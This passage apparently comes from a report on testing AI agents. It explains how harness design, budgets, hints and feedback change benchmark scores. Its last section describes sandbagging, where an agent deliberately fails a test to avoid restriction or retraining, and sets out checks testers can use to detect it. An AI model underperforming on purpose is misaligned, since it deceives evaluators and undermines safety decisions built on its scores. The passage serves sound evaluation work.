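An agent may also fail because its harness doesn't give the model something it needs. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and an agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in two harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
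|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations. The model did better with no reasoning effort in the Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how such a gap can arise. The harness that ARC Prize used at the time discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3%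 to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra support the explanation.

Astra can clearly score above 62.7% on these games, but that score isn't an error. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Adapter to see how a model does with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes many reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

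A harness can also change which model looks better. Li and colleagues ran ten *AgencyBench* scenarios in three harnesses. In their own harness, GPT-5.2 scored 57.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8%. In Anthropic's harness, Claude rose to 71.3% and GPT-5.2 fell to 53.5%. Li and colleagues call this a home-field advantage, but ten scenarios are a small sample, and models don't always do better in their developer's harness. In *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% of all tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness and 20.5% in OpenClaw.

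A tester can check for this problem by rerunning the failed scenarios in at least one other harness, including the one the developer recommends, and reading the records for information that the model lost. If the failures disappear, they show a limit of the original combination of model and harness. The hospital may still care about that limit, since it has to decide whether to install that combination.

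### Weak preparation and deliberate failure

Agents can also fail because testers gave them too little time, guidance or computing power. AISI limits its short cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over the years, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Within the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it did the same on the sixth when the limit was removed.

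To check whether the budget is too small, testers can raise it until results stop improving. On the 32-step network, results were still improving at 100 million tokens, so the averages there are not upper limits on the models' ability. Testers should also record why each run ended. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of professional services work, some agents ran out of steps, while others delivered work that met none of the criteria. Only the first kind of failure suggests that more steps might help.

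A tester can check whether an agent failed for lack of guidance by adding hints. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose an experiment, which they did not run, that repeats a failed task with slightly more information each time and keeps everything else the same. If a small hint reliably leads to success, the agent may have lacked a fact rather than an ability. Sun and colleagues attribute about three quarters of one agent's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, often because it lacked specialist knowledge. For those tasks, a short manual would be a useful first hint.

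Feedback can serve a similar purpose. When an agent's work fell short in *AgencyBench*, a simulated user told it which criteria it had missed and why. GPT-5.2 reached the pass mark in 28.1% of cases with up to one round of feedback and 53.1% with up to two, while DeepSeek-V3.2 reached it in 9.4% both times. GPT-5.2 could therefore do more than its first result suggested, but few real users would list its faults so precisely.

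An agent might also fail deliberately, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*. If it infers that a high score will lead its developer to restrict or retrain it, it could make mistakes that look like ordinary inability. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring and people have less reason to question it.

A tester can run the same scenario but tell the agent different things about what a high score will lead to. If the agent does much worse when success would bring restrictions, the low score doesn't represent its ability. On a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a model that guesses should get about 25 right, and it would get ten or fewer less than once in a thousand times. A score that low suggests the model recognises the right answers and avoids them, although a faulty answer key could have the same effect.

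Testers with access to training can also train the model on a few examples of successful work. If its performance then jumps on quite different tasks, it probably had the ability already. None of these checks can rule out deliberate failure, because an agent might hold back no matter what it is told and convincingly imitate an agent that lacks the ability. If it regularly does work in real use that it failed to do in the test, that record may be the best evidence.
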